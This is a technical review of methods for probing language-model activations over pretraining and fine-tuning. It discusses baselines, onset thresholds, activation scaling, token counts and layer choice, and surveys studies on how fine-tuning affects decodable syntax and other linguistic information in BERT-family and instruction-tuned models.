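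A floor shows how much the words could explain. To test whether the probe relied on them, the study used pairs on moral judgement in four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles in the sentence. It trained the probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, whose distinguishing words hardly overlap with the others. On the finished model, the probe scored 0.848 on average and the words-only classifier 0.598. Training the probe on all four constructions gave a score of 0.858, only 0.01 higher. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's score on the held-out construction started at 0.55, reached 0.67 by step 2,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000.

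This rules out a probe that has merely memorised particular words, but not one that detects whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. "Safe" and "welcome" have good associations, and "hurt" and "unwelcome" have bad ones. Activations can represent what such words have in common, whereas the words-only classifier treats every word as unrelated to the others. Some pairs don't fit this explanation. Giving bread to a "hungry" stranger counts as moral and giving it to a "wealthy" one doesn't, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word, and transfer was at least 0.80 for every construction. A stricter baseline would be a classifier on word vectors that ignore context, like the GloVe classifier Liu and colleagues used.

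### The wording of the threshold

All four onsets use the same threshold, an average accuracy of 0.70. A fixed threshold delays the onset of any probe with a low ceiling. A probe that rises from 0.50 to 0.77 has to complete 74% of its rise to reach 0.70, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.97 has to complete only 43%. The moral judgement and syntax probes ended at 0.77, so they would have crossed the threshold later even if all four curves had had the same shape.

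Thresholds defined as a share of the best score adapt to the ceiling, but they are sensitive to where the curve starts. For a curve that rises from s to m, a threshold of q times the maximum falls at this share of the rise:

$$\frac{qm - s}{m - s}$$

The probe in the earlier example, which goes from 0.60 to 0.90, passes 90% of its maximum after 70% of its rise. A probe that goes from 0.10 to 0.60 passes the same threshold at 0.54, after 88% of its rise. Suppose the network learns both properties at the same speed, with each probe's distance to its maximum shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10,000 steps. The first probe passes its threshold at about step 12,000 and the second at about step 21,000, so the network appears to learn the second property much later. If the threshold is 90% of the rise instead, it lies at 0.87 for the first probe and 0.55 for the second, and both pass it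 at about step 23,000.

A threshold based on the maximum also gives odd results when a score doesn't rise. RoBERTa did best on one reasoning test at step 0, so by this definition it had passed every threshold before training began. If a score is still climbing when training stops, a longer run would have a higher maximum and probably a later onset. Reporting several thresholds shows whether the order in which two properties emerge depends on the threshold. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, for example, marked both 90 and 95% of the maximum on their plots.

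### Accuracy that has stopped changing

On the 1B OLMo 2, the moral vocabulary probe had an average accuracy of 0.942 at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000. With 96 test sentences, that difference is about one sentence. Once a probe has saturated like this, two checkpoints with the same accuracy may represent the property quite differently. A harder dataset can help distinguish them, as can the codelength, which kept improving in BERT after F1 had levelled off.

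*When Probing Accuracy Saturates* uses the noise test described earlier for this purpose and calls the measure fragility. It adds noise only to the test activations, so the probe stays the same. The critical noise, σ\*, is the amount of noise that brings accuracy below 0.60, and a low σ\* means the representation is fragile.

For a linear probe, one can work out what the noise does. Let m be an example's distance from the probe's boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. Noise with standard deviation σ in every direction shifts the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation. The probe then gets the example right with probability

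$$\Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example is on the right side at the same distance m, accuracy falls to 0.60 when σ is about 4m. Critical noise therefore measures how far the examples lie from the boundary, and this distance can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%.

The results seemed to support the idea. For the moral vocabulary probe, the critical noise averaged over layers was 0.5 at step 0, about 18 from step 4,000 to step 10,000, and 4.7 at step 36,000. At step 10,000, critical noise was nearly 15 times as high in the late layers as in the early ones. Part of the early rise is automatic, though, because a layer gets the lowest value on the scale if its probe accuracy is below 0.60 without any noise. Its critical noise therefore jumps when accuracy first passes 0.60.

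### The size of the activations

The formula also shows why these comparisons fail. If every activation doubles in size, every distance m doubles, and so does the critical noise, although the classes are as easy to separate as before. In the 1B OLMo 2, activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones.

The study therefore rescaled the activations to the same root mean square at every layer and checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The critical noise was now 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so it no longer declined. Late layers still tolerated about twice as much noise as early ones, but at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the critical noise no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers. The paper doesn't claim that the remaining difference between layers is real, because layers also differ in how their activations are spread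 across directions. For moral judgement, the critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 without rescaling and rose from 4.1 to 5.9 with it. The paper calls the rescaled values flat, although they rose by 44%.

The claim in the paper's title, that fragility reveals changes during pretraining that accuracy misses, therefore has little support left. The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer because it assumes the layer's scale is fixed. Its own results contradict this assumption across checkpoints. Without rescaling, the average critical noise fell to about a quarter of its peak, and with rescaling it didn't fall at all. This is very unlikely unless the scale of individual layers changed during training. Unscaled noise is safe for comparing two properties at the same layer of the same checkpoint, but not for following a layer through training.

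### Equal accuracy after fine-tuning

The paper's best evidence for fragility comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised text. The study fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales, another on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin's writing.

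After the models were trained, the moral vocabulary probe's accuracy at its best layer was 0.740 for the fables and 0.750 for both Darwin and the moral statements. The critical noise was 7.4 for the fables, 6.9 for Darwin and 5.6 for the moral statements. The model trained on the statements had nearly memorised them, and the paper suggests that memorising templates left its moral representations closer to the probe's boundary.

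Even this comparison, at matched layers, was not free of the scale problem, because activations in the statement model were about 10% smaller on average. The first measurements also used only five noise levels, each about three times the last, and most layers never failed even at the highest. When the author rescaled the activations but kept this coarse grid, the order of the models reversed, which turned out to be an artefact of the grid. A second analysis calculated the critical noise directly from the examples' distances to the boundary:

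| Fine-tuning text | Critical noise | Critical noise after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Moral statements | 2.90 | 1.37 |
| The two other texts | 4.11 and 4.63 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

After rescaling, the statement model was still narrowly the most fragile. Its estimated difference from the fable model was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

According to the paper, rescaling removes about two-thirds of the gap. Much of that reduction comes from a change of units, because rescaled noise is measured in multiples of the activations' typical size, which was between 2.2 and 2.5 in these models. In relative terms, the closer of the two other models tolerated 42% more noise than the statement model before rescaling and 28% more after.

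Each text had only one fine-tuning run, so the interval doesn't include the variation between runs. The texts also differed in length, so a run of about 2 million tokens went through the fables eight times but the statements only four. The experiment is reasonable evidence that two models with equal probe accuracy can differ in how widely they separate the classes, but the effect is small and nobody has repeated the experiment.

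### Steps, tokens and passes over the text

Van der Wal and colleagues write that the learning phases of their GPT-type models occur at the same time as those of BERT. This is true if time is measured in training steps, but not if it is measured in tokens.

At the same step number, Pythia has processed more than 150 times as much text as BERT. A Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens, so 10,000 steps cover 21 billion. A BERT step covers 256 pairs of sentences, which average about 52 tokens per pair in the corpus that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues assembled. That makes roughly 13,000 tokens per step and 133 million in 10,000 steps. The BERT count depends on that corpus, but even if every pair had filled BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the total would have been 1.3 billion, a sixteenth of Pythia's.

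| State of training at step 10,000 | BERT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 133 million | 21 billion |
| Tokens the model had to predict | about 19 million | 21 billion |
| Share of the whole run | 0.5% | 7% |
| Share of one pass over the text | 2% | 7% |
| Learning rate | at its peak | falling since about step 2,000 |

The second row differs so much because BERT predicts only the blanked-out tokens, about 14% of the total, while Pythia predicts every token. The gap is more than 1,000-fold when counted in predictions.

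The right unit of training progress depends on the question. If only the amount of text mattered, Pythia's steep phase would have ended after about 64 steps, but it ended near step 10,000. This supports the earlier suggestion that grammar depends more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text. For a rare fact, the number of tokens is the better unit. The learning rate also confounds the comparison, since BERT's steep phase ends just as its learning rate peaks.

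The number of training steps is partly arbitrary even within one architecture, because it depends on the batch size. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 256 million sequences in a million steps of 256 sequences each, whereas one of the original settings covered the same number in 125,000 steps of 2,048. The probes for word-level grammar came close to their best scores after 20% of training, or 200,000 steps. If only the amount of text mattered, they would reach that point after 25,000 steps in that original setting. Readers can convert steps to tokens only if a study gives the number of tokens per step.

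### The choice of layer

A property's onset can also depend on how a study combines layers. On the 1B OLMo 2, the moral judgement probe's accuracy, averaged over all layers, first passed 0.70 at step 5,000. Its score on unseen constructions passed 0.70 by step 3,000, although that test is harder. This is probably because the harder test used a well-chosen layer, whereas the average included layers where the property is hard to decode. Once the property had emerged, it was easiest to decode in layers 8 to 10.

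Reporting only the best layer's accuracy tends to overstate it, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The study's six probes for different kinds of moral vocabulary, such as fairness or loyalty, each had only 16 test sentences. On the untrained network, the best layer's accuracy was between 62.5% and 75%. If the probes on all 16 layers were guessing independently, the best would average about 72%, so these scores are no evidence that the untrained network separates the classes. The bias shrinks as scores approach 100%, so the curve understates the improvement over training.

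The position of the best layer is even less stable. In the 7B Olmo 3, the best layer for moral vocabulary was 0 before training, 19 about halfway through the main stage and 10 at the end. By the halfway point, many layers scored near 100%, so the highest-scoring layer was mostly a matter of chance, and the paper treats both later results as the middle of the network. Probes that mix all layers avoid having to pick one, and their centre of gravity gives a steadier estimate of depth. A study that does pick a layer should do so on data not used for the final score.

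### Probes that succeed on an untrained network

A strong enough probe can learn a property by itself, which flattens the curve by raising its low scores. The extreme case is to train the whole network on the probing task, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did starting from five checkpoints of BERT. For part of speech, the network that started from random weights could match the one pretrained for all 2 million steps, so by this test pretraining would appear to have taught BERT nothing about part of speech.

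Linear probes can do something similar on a smaller scale. On untrained BERT, some of them used the random network itself. The probes for sentiment and inference relied almost entirely on the last layer, where random but consistent attention had mixed information from other words into each vector.

Van der Wal and colleagues guard against this by reporting the codelength ratio. Testing the probe on unseen words also helps. The moral judgement probe on the untrained OLMo 2 did little better than guessing on unseen constructions. A study that compares model sizes needs an untrained network of each size, because a wider random network gives the probe more numbers to work with.

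### Width and labels

Width is constant across the checkpoints of one model, so it matters mainly for comparisons between sizes. The number of labels can distort comparisons between checkpoints as well as between sizes. Under the label law for safety probes, part of the effect of model size at a fixed label count comes from the probe learning faster.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates* leaves open whether OLMo 2's probe scores for moral judgement and syntax levelled off at 0.77 because the model represents these properties poorly or because the probe detects them poorly. It proposes repeating the test on models with 7B and 32B parameters. If only the moral judgement score rose, the paper would conclude that the model was the limit. But a larger model could score higher just because its probe needs fewer labels, and the probe for moral judgement had only 160 training pairs. Adding labels at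 1B would test more directly whether the model or the probe is the limit.

### Controls on OLMo and Apertus

In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) applied some of the strictest controls to date. They tested whether exam questions that mostly require knowledge, as in anatomy or law, produce recognisably different activations from those that mostly require reasoning, as in algebra or logic. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects.

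They first followed seven checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 and eleven of the 8B Apertus. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 28% to 59% in Olmo 3 and from 26% to 62% in Apertus; guessing would score 25%. The probe's macro-F1 changed much less, rising from about 0.81 to about 0.84 for Olmo 3 and staying around 0.79 for Apertus. They also measured the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the spread within the groups so that the scale of the activations doesn't affect it. Averaged over the layers' outputs, this ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.16 in Olmo 3 and rose from 0.25 to 0.32 in Apertus. They drew no conclusion about a general trend because they had only one run of each model and the two series covered different training stages.

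They ran more controls on five finished models with 7B to 31B parameters, using eight subjects of each kind. A probe could succeed by recognising subjects instead of the type of question, so they tested it on subjects it hadn't been trained on. For example, when the 16 subjects were split arbitrarily by alphabetical order, a probe on Olmo 3 trained on questions from every subject reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on this meaningless distinction, and a test that treated each question as independent gave p = 0.0001. On new subjects, the score was 0.57 and no longer significant.

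To get a p-value for the real distinction, they repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 subjects into two groups of eight. They chose the best layer again and retrained the probe for each division, so the choice of layer couldn't inflate the result. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one. In all five models, the real division had a macro-F1 between 0.78 and 0.81, with p below 0.005.

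The comparison with the words of the questions was less favourable. A classifier on short character sequences from the prompt, without any network, scored 0.755. To compare them fairly, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad reduced both the text features and the activations to 64 dimensions and used the same kind of classifier on both. The activations did better by only 0.017 to 0.070, which was not significant in any model. The top 5% of gaps among the random divisions began at 0.11 to 0.13, so a smaller advantage would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the activations could discard a property that the network encodes weakly, but keeping enough dimensions for 95% of the variance gave similar gaps.

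These results don't prove that the models lack a distinction between knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers planted an artificial signal in Olmo 3's activations, their test with the prompt's words removed missed it in all ten trials at strengths up to two standard deviations, and found it in only five of ten at four. The checkpoint runs also lacked the prompt-only baseline and the matched dimensions. The baseline would be easy to add because the questions, and therefore its score, are the same at every checkpoint. Without it, the steady 0.79 for Apertus may reflect little more than the vocabulary of the subjects.

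### What a sound comparison reports

- The score of a words-only classifier on the same split, with related examples kept together.
- The same probe's score on an untrained network of each size.
- The start and the maximum of each curve, and onsets at several shares of the rise.
- Training time in both steps and tokens, with the peak of the learning rate and any change of training stage marked.
- Scores for every layer, or the rule for choosing one and the data used to choose it.
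- Whether the activations were rescaled at each layer and checkpoint.
- The number of labels and of input dimensions, with results for more than one label count if model sizes differ.
- A measure such as codelength wherever accuracy has levelled off.
- The spread between splits, probe seeds and, if available, pretraining seeds.

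## What does fine-tuning do to information that was decodable?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the network on a smaller dataset, such as sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. For encoders such as BERT, researchers usually add a small output layer and adjust all the weights on a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples. This training rewards only correct labels, so it creates no pressure to keep information that the task doesn't need, such as the grammatical class of each word.

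Researchers measure the effect of fine-tuning by probing a model on the same text before and after. For the second measurement, they can train a new probe or reuse the first one.

### A new probe or the old one

A new probe tests whether the property is still decodable from a layer. The old probe tests whether the tuned model still encodes it in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation h of some example to h + Δ. The old probe, with weights w and constant b, then gives the score

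$$w\cdot(h+\Delta)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot\Delta.$$

If Δ is the same for every example, all scores move by the same amount. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, but the probe's threshold is now in the wrong place. Suppose the two classes had average scores of +2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 1, which made the probe 98% accurate. A shift of +3 moves the averages to +5 and +1. The probe now labels almost everything positive and is 58% accurate, although its AUROC is still 0.998. Resetting the threshold restores the original accuracy. If Δ differs between examples in a way that changes the ranking, only a new probe can help.

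| New probe | Old probe | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the property lies along much the same direction as before |
| works | fails | the activations have shifted or rotated |
| fails | fails | this kind of probe can no longer decode the property in this layer |
| fails | works | the new probe had too few labels or unsuitable settings |

If the old and new probes are of the same kind, the result in the last row must be an artefact, because the new probe could have had the same weights as the old one.

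Angles above 80° between BERT runs suggest that a probe trained on one pretraining run is useless on another. A base model's probe is more likely to work on a fine-tuned version of that model, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) tested both new and reused probes on BERT. The probes predict which of 34 classes a word belongs to in its context, for example whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. After BERT was fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, a new probe on layer 11 had an F1 of 0.735, 0.100 lower than before. Reused probes did worst in the top layers. The lower layers changed little, and fine-tuning on a sentence-level task such as recognising paraphrases changed the upper layers less than tagging did.

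At layer 11, the distance from a perfect score grew by about 60% after fine-tuning, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning preserves pretrained knowledge well is generous for that layer. Their probes were small neural networks with 1,024 hidden units, so linear probes might have shown a larger drop.

### Small losses in BERT as a whole

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of properties in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned BERT-Base separately on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on). They then trained new probes, again small neural networks. The table gives the base model's F1 and the change from it, in points, for each tuned model and for a network with random weights.

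| Property | Base model | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −6.15 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

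Scores varied by about 0.5 points between probing runs and 0.7 between fine-tuning runs, so many of these changes are noise. Merchant and colleagues found no "catastrophic forgetting", the sudden loss of earlier learning that can occur when a neural network is trained on something new.

The losses look larger as a share of the gain from pretraining. The base model scored 15.04 points higher than the random network on semantic roles, and tuning on SQuAD removed 2.90 of those points, or 19%. Tuning on parsing removed 20% of the gain on coreference, but that drop is only 1.22 points, which is close to the noise. Most of the decodable information survived in every case.

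To find where the network had changed, they used representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels. They computed how similar each pair of 5,000 token vectors was within the base model and again within the tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the layer still arranges the tokens in the same way. After tuning on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84. The SQuAD model resembled the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged. The parsing model diverged at layers 4 and 5, and probes for grammatical structure also improved from about layer 5.

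Freezing layers during fine-tuning led to the same conclusion. MNLI accuracy barely dropped unless even the last two layers were frozen. SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers to maintain accuracy, and parsing performance dropped even when fewer layers were frozen.

The probing results may understate the effect of fine-tuning because the probes mostly ran on text from outside the tuning task. The similarity analysis showed much larger changes on sentences from the tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. Probing for syntax on MNLI's own sentence pairs might have shown bigger losses, but it would have required grammatical labels for those sentences.

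### Large losses in the upper layers

*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) compared BERT with RoBERTa and XLNet, a model that learns to predict the tokens of a text in varying orders. Linear probes on each layer predicted part of speech, phrase boundaries and semantic tags. Most fine-tuned BERT models kept this information in full up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began to decline at layer 5, and accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

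This doesn't contradict Merchant and colleagues, since a network can lose information from its last layers and keep it in lower ones. The best layer of a tuned RoBERTa or XLNet was always within 2% of the best layer before tuning. Probing only XLNet's last layer would have shown massive forgetting, while probing all its layers would have shown almost none.

A second experiment looked at individual positions in the activation vectors, or neurons. There are 9,984 of them, 768 in each of the 12 layers and in the initial word vectors. Durrani and colleagues ranked them by their weight in a probe for part of speech, then trained probes on only the top 5% or the bottom 5%. The top 5% gave at least 94.7% accuracy in every model, tuned or not. The bottom 5% gave these accuracies:

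| Fine-tuning task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |

In the base models, even the least useful neurons were enough to predict part of speech, so the information was highly redundant. Fine-tuning removed much of this redundancy from RoBERTa and XLNet but hardly any from BERT. The least useful neurons in a tuned model probably come largely from its upper layers, so this experiment partly repeats the layer results.

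Durrani and colleagues also found that the upper layers kept more linguistic information after tuning on RTE, MRPC (paraphrase) and STS (sentence similarity) than after tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. They suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic knowledge, but those tasks also have by far the smallest datasets. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MRPC and STS have only a few thousand each, compared with 67,000 for SST-2, over 100,000 for QNLI and about 400,000 for MNLI. All the models were tuned with the same settings. If those included the number of passes over the data, the models tuned on the smaller datasets trained for far fewer steps, which could explain why they kept more information. Tuning on 2,500 examples of MNLI would distinguish between the two explanations.

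### Syntax during fine-tuning

Probing during fine-tuning shows how long the losses continue. In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on six tasks, with five seeds per task. They saved ten checkpoints in each of three passes over the training data. At each checkpoint, they trained a structural probe, which estimates how far apart words are in the grammatical tree, on layer 7, where such probes recover BERT's syntax best before fine-tuning.

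The researchers used two scores for these distances. The first is the share of correct links in the tree that connects all the words with the shortest total distance, and the second is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The first is more sensitive to small changes in distance. If two possible neighbours of a word lie at distances 1.0 and 1.1, a change of 0.2 can put a link in the wrong place, but it hardly affects the ranking of all the distances.

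Fine-tuning on either kind of parsing sharply improved the syntax scores in the first few checkpoints, and the gains lasted. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered the scores throughout. The tagger was already 95% accurate at the second checkpoint and ended at 97%, so the syntax scores kept falling long after the model had mostly learned the task. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues explain the loss by noting that tagging rarely requires the whole syntax tree, because the neighbouring words are usually enough to determine a word's part of speech.

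The paper describes syntax as mostly preserved for question answering, paraphrases and semantic roles, where the rank correlation stayed fairly stable. But for semantic roles, the share of correct links fell by about 12 points almost immediately, which is a large loss for a task that depends on who did what to whom and hardly fits that description.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues present their results as evidence against Merchant and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning is conservative. But the two studies agree on the tasks they share, with parsing reinforcing syntax and SQuAD weakening it a little. The largest losses came from fine-tuning on tagging and semantic roles, which Merchant and colleagues did not do. It is also unclear how much syntactic information the network lost, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues probed only layer 7 and the tree may have become easier to decode in other layers.

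Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, fine-tuned BERT on text scrambled to remove direct cues to which words form a phrase. The structural probe's scores worsened steadily during tuning. They conclude that the model lost much, but not all, of its syntactic information. Yet the same tuning made BERT's activations easier to match to recordings of human brain activity.

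### Scores that change because of pooling or attention

A probe on a whole sentence needs one vector per sentence, which can be the vector of the special first token that encoders use for classification or the average of all the token vectors. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) showed that this choice can determine whether fine-tuning seems to add knowledge.

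They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, including SST-2 and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They used linear probes, including one for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The table gives the average change in this probe's accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
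|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA, a grammar task, made more information about word order available in the first token's vector, but that information was already in the other tokens' vectors. Probes that read the first token improved after tuning, and most of the gain disappeared when they read the average of the tokens instead. In nearly all cases, a probe on the tuned model's first token did no better than one on the untuned model's average.

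Attention offers a mechanism for this. For each token, an attention head assigns weights a<sub>i</sub> to the tokens in the text, and these add up to 1. The entropy of the weights,

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i,$$

measures how widely the head spreads its attention. It is 0 bits if all the weight falls on one token and 4.3 bits if 20 tokens share it equally. Mosbach and colleagues tuned RoBERTa on CoLA twice, once with the classifier on the first token and once on the average. With the first token, its attention entropy rose strongly in the last three layers, so it was drawing on more of the sentence. With the average, the entropy changed little.

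The losses after tuning on SST-2 appear with both pooling methods, so pooling doesn't explain them. Mosbach and colleagues looked for wider damage by testing how well the tuned models predicted blanked-out words. They attached the original output layer from pretraining to each tuned model and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity rose for both tasks, more for SST-2, and most of the increase came from the last layers.

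But this test has the same weakness as a reused probe. The old output layer was trained on activations arranged as they were before tuning, so a rotation or shift alone would make its predictions worse. Showing that the information about words was gone would require training a new output layer on each tuned model. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the models had lost the linguistic information or no longer encoded it linearly.

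Their results also support the suspicion about dataset size. The batch size and number of passes they report imply about 230 training steps for RTE, 800 for CoLA and 2,100 for SST-2. Fine-tuning on RTE mostly changed the probe scores very little, while fine-tuning on SST-2 changed them a lot.

### How the tuned property itself changes

Fine-tuning also makes the property it trains easier to extract, even when a strong probe could already recover it. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers and 4.4 million parameters to 12 layers and 110 million, and probed each for the task they had tuned it on.

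They combined a neural-network probe with a method that trains no classifier. It divides the labelled examples into clusters, each containing only one label, so that the regions the clusters span don't overlap. If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. Extra clusters mean that some label is scattered over several regions. For the last layer of the smallest BERT, the results were:

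| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Type of question (50 labels) | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

For part of speech, fine-tuning made the geometry far simpler but improved the neural-network probe by less than a point. That probe could already handle the scattered clusters before tuning, so a linear probe would probably have shown a larger gain. Fine-tuning may also scatter the labels of properties that the task doesn't need, which could explain some of the losses in other studies.

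In BERT-Base, the labels of four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning. For these tasks, fine-tuning moved every label further from its nearest neighbour in the last layer. Larger activations alone could increase these distances, but Zhou and Srikumar found that the clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts. The pattern of distances between labels in the upper layers still resembled the one before fine-tuning.

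Separating the training examples more widely doesn't guarantee better results on new ones. In a 4-layer BERT tuned to identify the function of prepositions, probe accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. This model also ended up with the largest mismatch between how the labels were arranged in the training data and in the test data, with the correlation falling from 0.82 before tuning to 0.44 after. It was the only such case, and Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that the mismatch and the drop in accuracy are linked.

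### What the base model has to contain

How well fine-tuning works depends on what the base model has already learned. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of their RoBERTa pretraining checkpoints on eight benchmarks and recorded how much pretraining was needed to reach 97% of the best score on each. CoLA needed 16% of pretraining and SST-2 needed 32%. MNLI, SQuAD and two other sentence-pair tasks took longer. ReCoRD, a reading task that requires common sense, took longer still, and the Winograd pronoun task came last, after all the probes.

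The benchmarks therefore followed roughly the same order as the probes, from grammar to common sense. Pairs of tasks with the same format make this more convincing. ReCoRD needed more pretraining than SQuAD, and a Winograd task recast in MNLI's format needed more than MNLI. Since the format is the same within each pair, the difference probably comes from the knowledge required.

More pretraining didn't always help, as MNLI scores dropped slightly towards the end. Liu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every checkpoint because tuning them separately would have taken too much compute, so the drop may only mean that the last checkpoints needed different settings.

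Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from five pretraining checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. For most tasks, the largest improvements came between steps 1,000 and 20,000, as they did for probe scores. Starting from step 20,000 gave 90 to 95% of the best result on most tasks, while starting from step 5,000 was not enough. As mentioned earlier, part of speech was an exception because fine-tuning could teach it to a random network. Grammatical relations kept improving up to the last checkpoint. Question answering became usable only after more than 20,000 steps, but the next checkpoint was at 2 million, so the change could have happened almost anywhere in between.

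They infer that pretraining for about 10,000 steps, or 133 million tokens, already makes an encoder useful, and that about 60 languages have that much text in one large web collection. The estimate is slightly optimistic because they did not fine-tune from step 10,000, and the first starting point that worked well, step 20,000, corresponds to about 266 million tokens. Longer pretraining also helped the fine-tuned models on kinds of text not seen in fine-tuning, especially for the harder tasks.

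A few passes of fine-tuning can therefore make information available if pretraining has nearly done so already, but they can't supply missing knowledge. For example, a checkpoint that lacks common sense won't learn it from a few thousand pronoun puzzles.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

For GPT-type models, fine-tuning usually means instruction tuning. Developers train the base model on examples of requests and good responses, then often on judgements of which of two responses is better. The model still has to predict the next token, which takes more general knowledge of language than an encoder needs to label reviews. Results showing that fine-tuned encoders lose syntactic information may therefore overstate how much instruction tuning removes.

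*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. Tuning left facts stored in the same places, but it adapted the base model's representations of them and added new representations.

Truthfulness and refusal could each be represented by a single direction in the activations. The truthfulness direction was very similar in the base and tuned models, and the base model's direction also worked for steering the tuned model. The refusal direction differed between the two models, and the base model's version transferred poorly to the tuned model.

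A plausible explanation is that pretraining and instruction tuning teach different things, though the comparison of directions doesn't test this. A model that predicts text written by people benefits from telling true statements from false ones, as in the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues. Ordinary text gives it far less reason to represent whether an assistant should decline a request, so instruction tuning has to build much of that representation.

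To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons instead of comparing a direction. These neurons affect how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but they could not explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models.

The Amber results on truth are consistent with this, since a direction from halfway through pretraining still steered the finished chat model. But steering is a looser test than classification, because an added vector only has to push the activations in roughly the right direction, while a reused probe also needs a correct threshold and must be unaffected by whatever else tuning has changed.

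Whether a base-model probe works on a tuned model therefore likely depends on the property being probed. A truth probe is a reasonable candidate for reuse once its threshold has been checked. A refusal probe probably needs retraining. Even a new probe with the same accuracy as the old one can have a smaller margin, as happened in the copies of OLMo 2 tuned on fables and moral statements.

### Forgotten, unused or moved

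A model that stops showing an ability after fine-tuning may have lost the information, kept it without using it, or encoded it in a new way. Each explanation requires different evidence.

The case for forgetting is strongest when new probes, including nonlinear ones, fail at every layer despite having enough labels. None of the encoder studies shows this for any property. The scrambled-text experiment comes closest, but some syntax was still decodable. In XLNet, part-of-speech probes come close to failing on the fine-tuned upper layers, but the lower layers keep the information almost intact.

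It is easier to show that a tuned model leaves information unused. Behavioural tests have shown that models tuned on MNLI often judge whether one sentence follows from another by how many words the two share, and pay little attention to syntax. Merchant and colleagues could still decode syntax from such a model almost as well as before tuning. They infer that the information remains available but may not influence the final prediction. So a change in a model's answers after tuning is weak evidence that it has lost the underlying knowledge.

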